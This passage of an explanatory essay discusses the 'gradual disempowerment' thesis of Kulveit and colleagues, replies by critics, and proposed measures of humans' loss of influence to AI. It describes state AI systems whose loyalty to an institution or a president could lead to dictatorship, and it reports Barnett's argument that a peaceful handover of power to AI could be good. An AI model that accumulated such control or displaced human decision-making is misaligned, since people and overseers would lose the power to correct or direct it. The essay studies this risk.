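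A co-author of the paper replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but someone who can't earn a wage may starve, so people would depend on the state's goodwill. The state's own AI systems are a further problem, because ministers may end up signing whatever the systems prepare if these are loyal to the institution, and the country is on its way to a dictatorship if they are loyal to the president.

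The same author compared people's future position to that of the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he has no say in how they are spent. A critic pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was driven from the throne. The critic's argument is stronger. The king's position shows that someone can keep a title after losing power, but his predecessors gave up power largely because of violence or the threat of it, which is closer to the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to set aside.

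For most people, however, it may not matter much who is right about the owners. In the invented example, the state can stop paying its citizens whether the profits belong to AI systems, a thousand shareholders or a relative of the president. Davidson's objection changes the final outcome but not the argument linking wages to representation.

In a forum comment on Kulveit's (2025) post linking to the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence through the industrial revolution, which few people regret. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history as a warning, because the English landowners started out rich and still lost their position. Barnett's comparison depends on what replaces people. The aristocrats lost power to other human beings, whose lives plainly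 mattered. The comparison can't settle whether the same is true of AI systems, which is much less certain.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that always acts in humanity's best interests and still thinks the result would be a catastrophe. People would hand over one decision after another because the AI decided better, until they had forgotten how to decide for themselves. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs. He assumes that nothing could compensate for a loss of autonomy, which many people would reject. Patients, for example, let surgeons decide how to operate without becoming slaves. Krook's case is stronger where people can no longer take the decisions back, though the problem then is lock-in.

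### Measuring a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest taxing income from AI, requiring human oversight of important decisions and giving people AI delegates to represent them. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the limits cost money and people will try to get around them. To measure the process better, they would track AI's share of national income as well as labour's, the proportion of large corporate decisions made by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws have become.

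In 2026 researchers proposed several ways to define what to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats the chance of recovering it as a separate quantity, so a society with little influence today may still be able to regain it. The scale is only conceptual and doesn't specify how influence is divided among people, so the figure could stay high while most citizens lost their influence to a few.

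*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) deals with one person who takes advice from an AI system, and starts from the outcomes she can still bring about. If she could once bring about all of these and more, she has lost control on any reasonable definition. If she has gained some options and lost others, whether she has lost control depends on how much weight each option gets. A whole society would nearly always be in the second position, since AI will give people new abilities as it takes away old ones.

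*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how institutions might lose the capacity for human judgement once they treat it as a slow and expensive step. It proposes indicators of this loss but takes its rates from older research, so the results are projections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, even within the armed forces, and suggests following the same systems over time to detect it early.

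The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, which looked at individual users, comes closest to a real measurement. They point out that the harm could spread beyond those users. If teams of people and AI systems produce work that doesn't reflect the people's values, and these teams outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting human values. But they describe Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and pervasive than anything they measured.

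Any of these indicators could also become a target. A government that had promised to keep labour's share of income at 60% could pay millions of people to do work that nobody wanted. The figure would stay up, but the workers would have no more power than if the state had sent them the money. A more informative test would be what happens when people stop cooperating, for example how long a port or a tax office keeps running during a strike. If strikes that used to close a port within a day no longer delay a single ship, its workers have lost their leverage, whatever they are paid.
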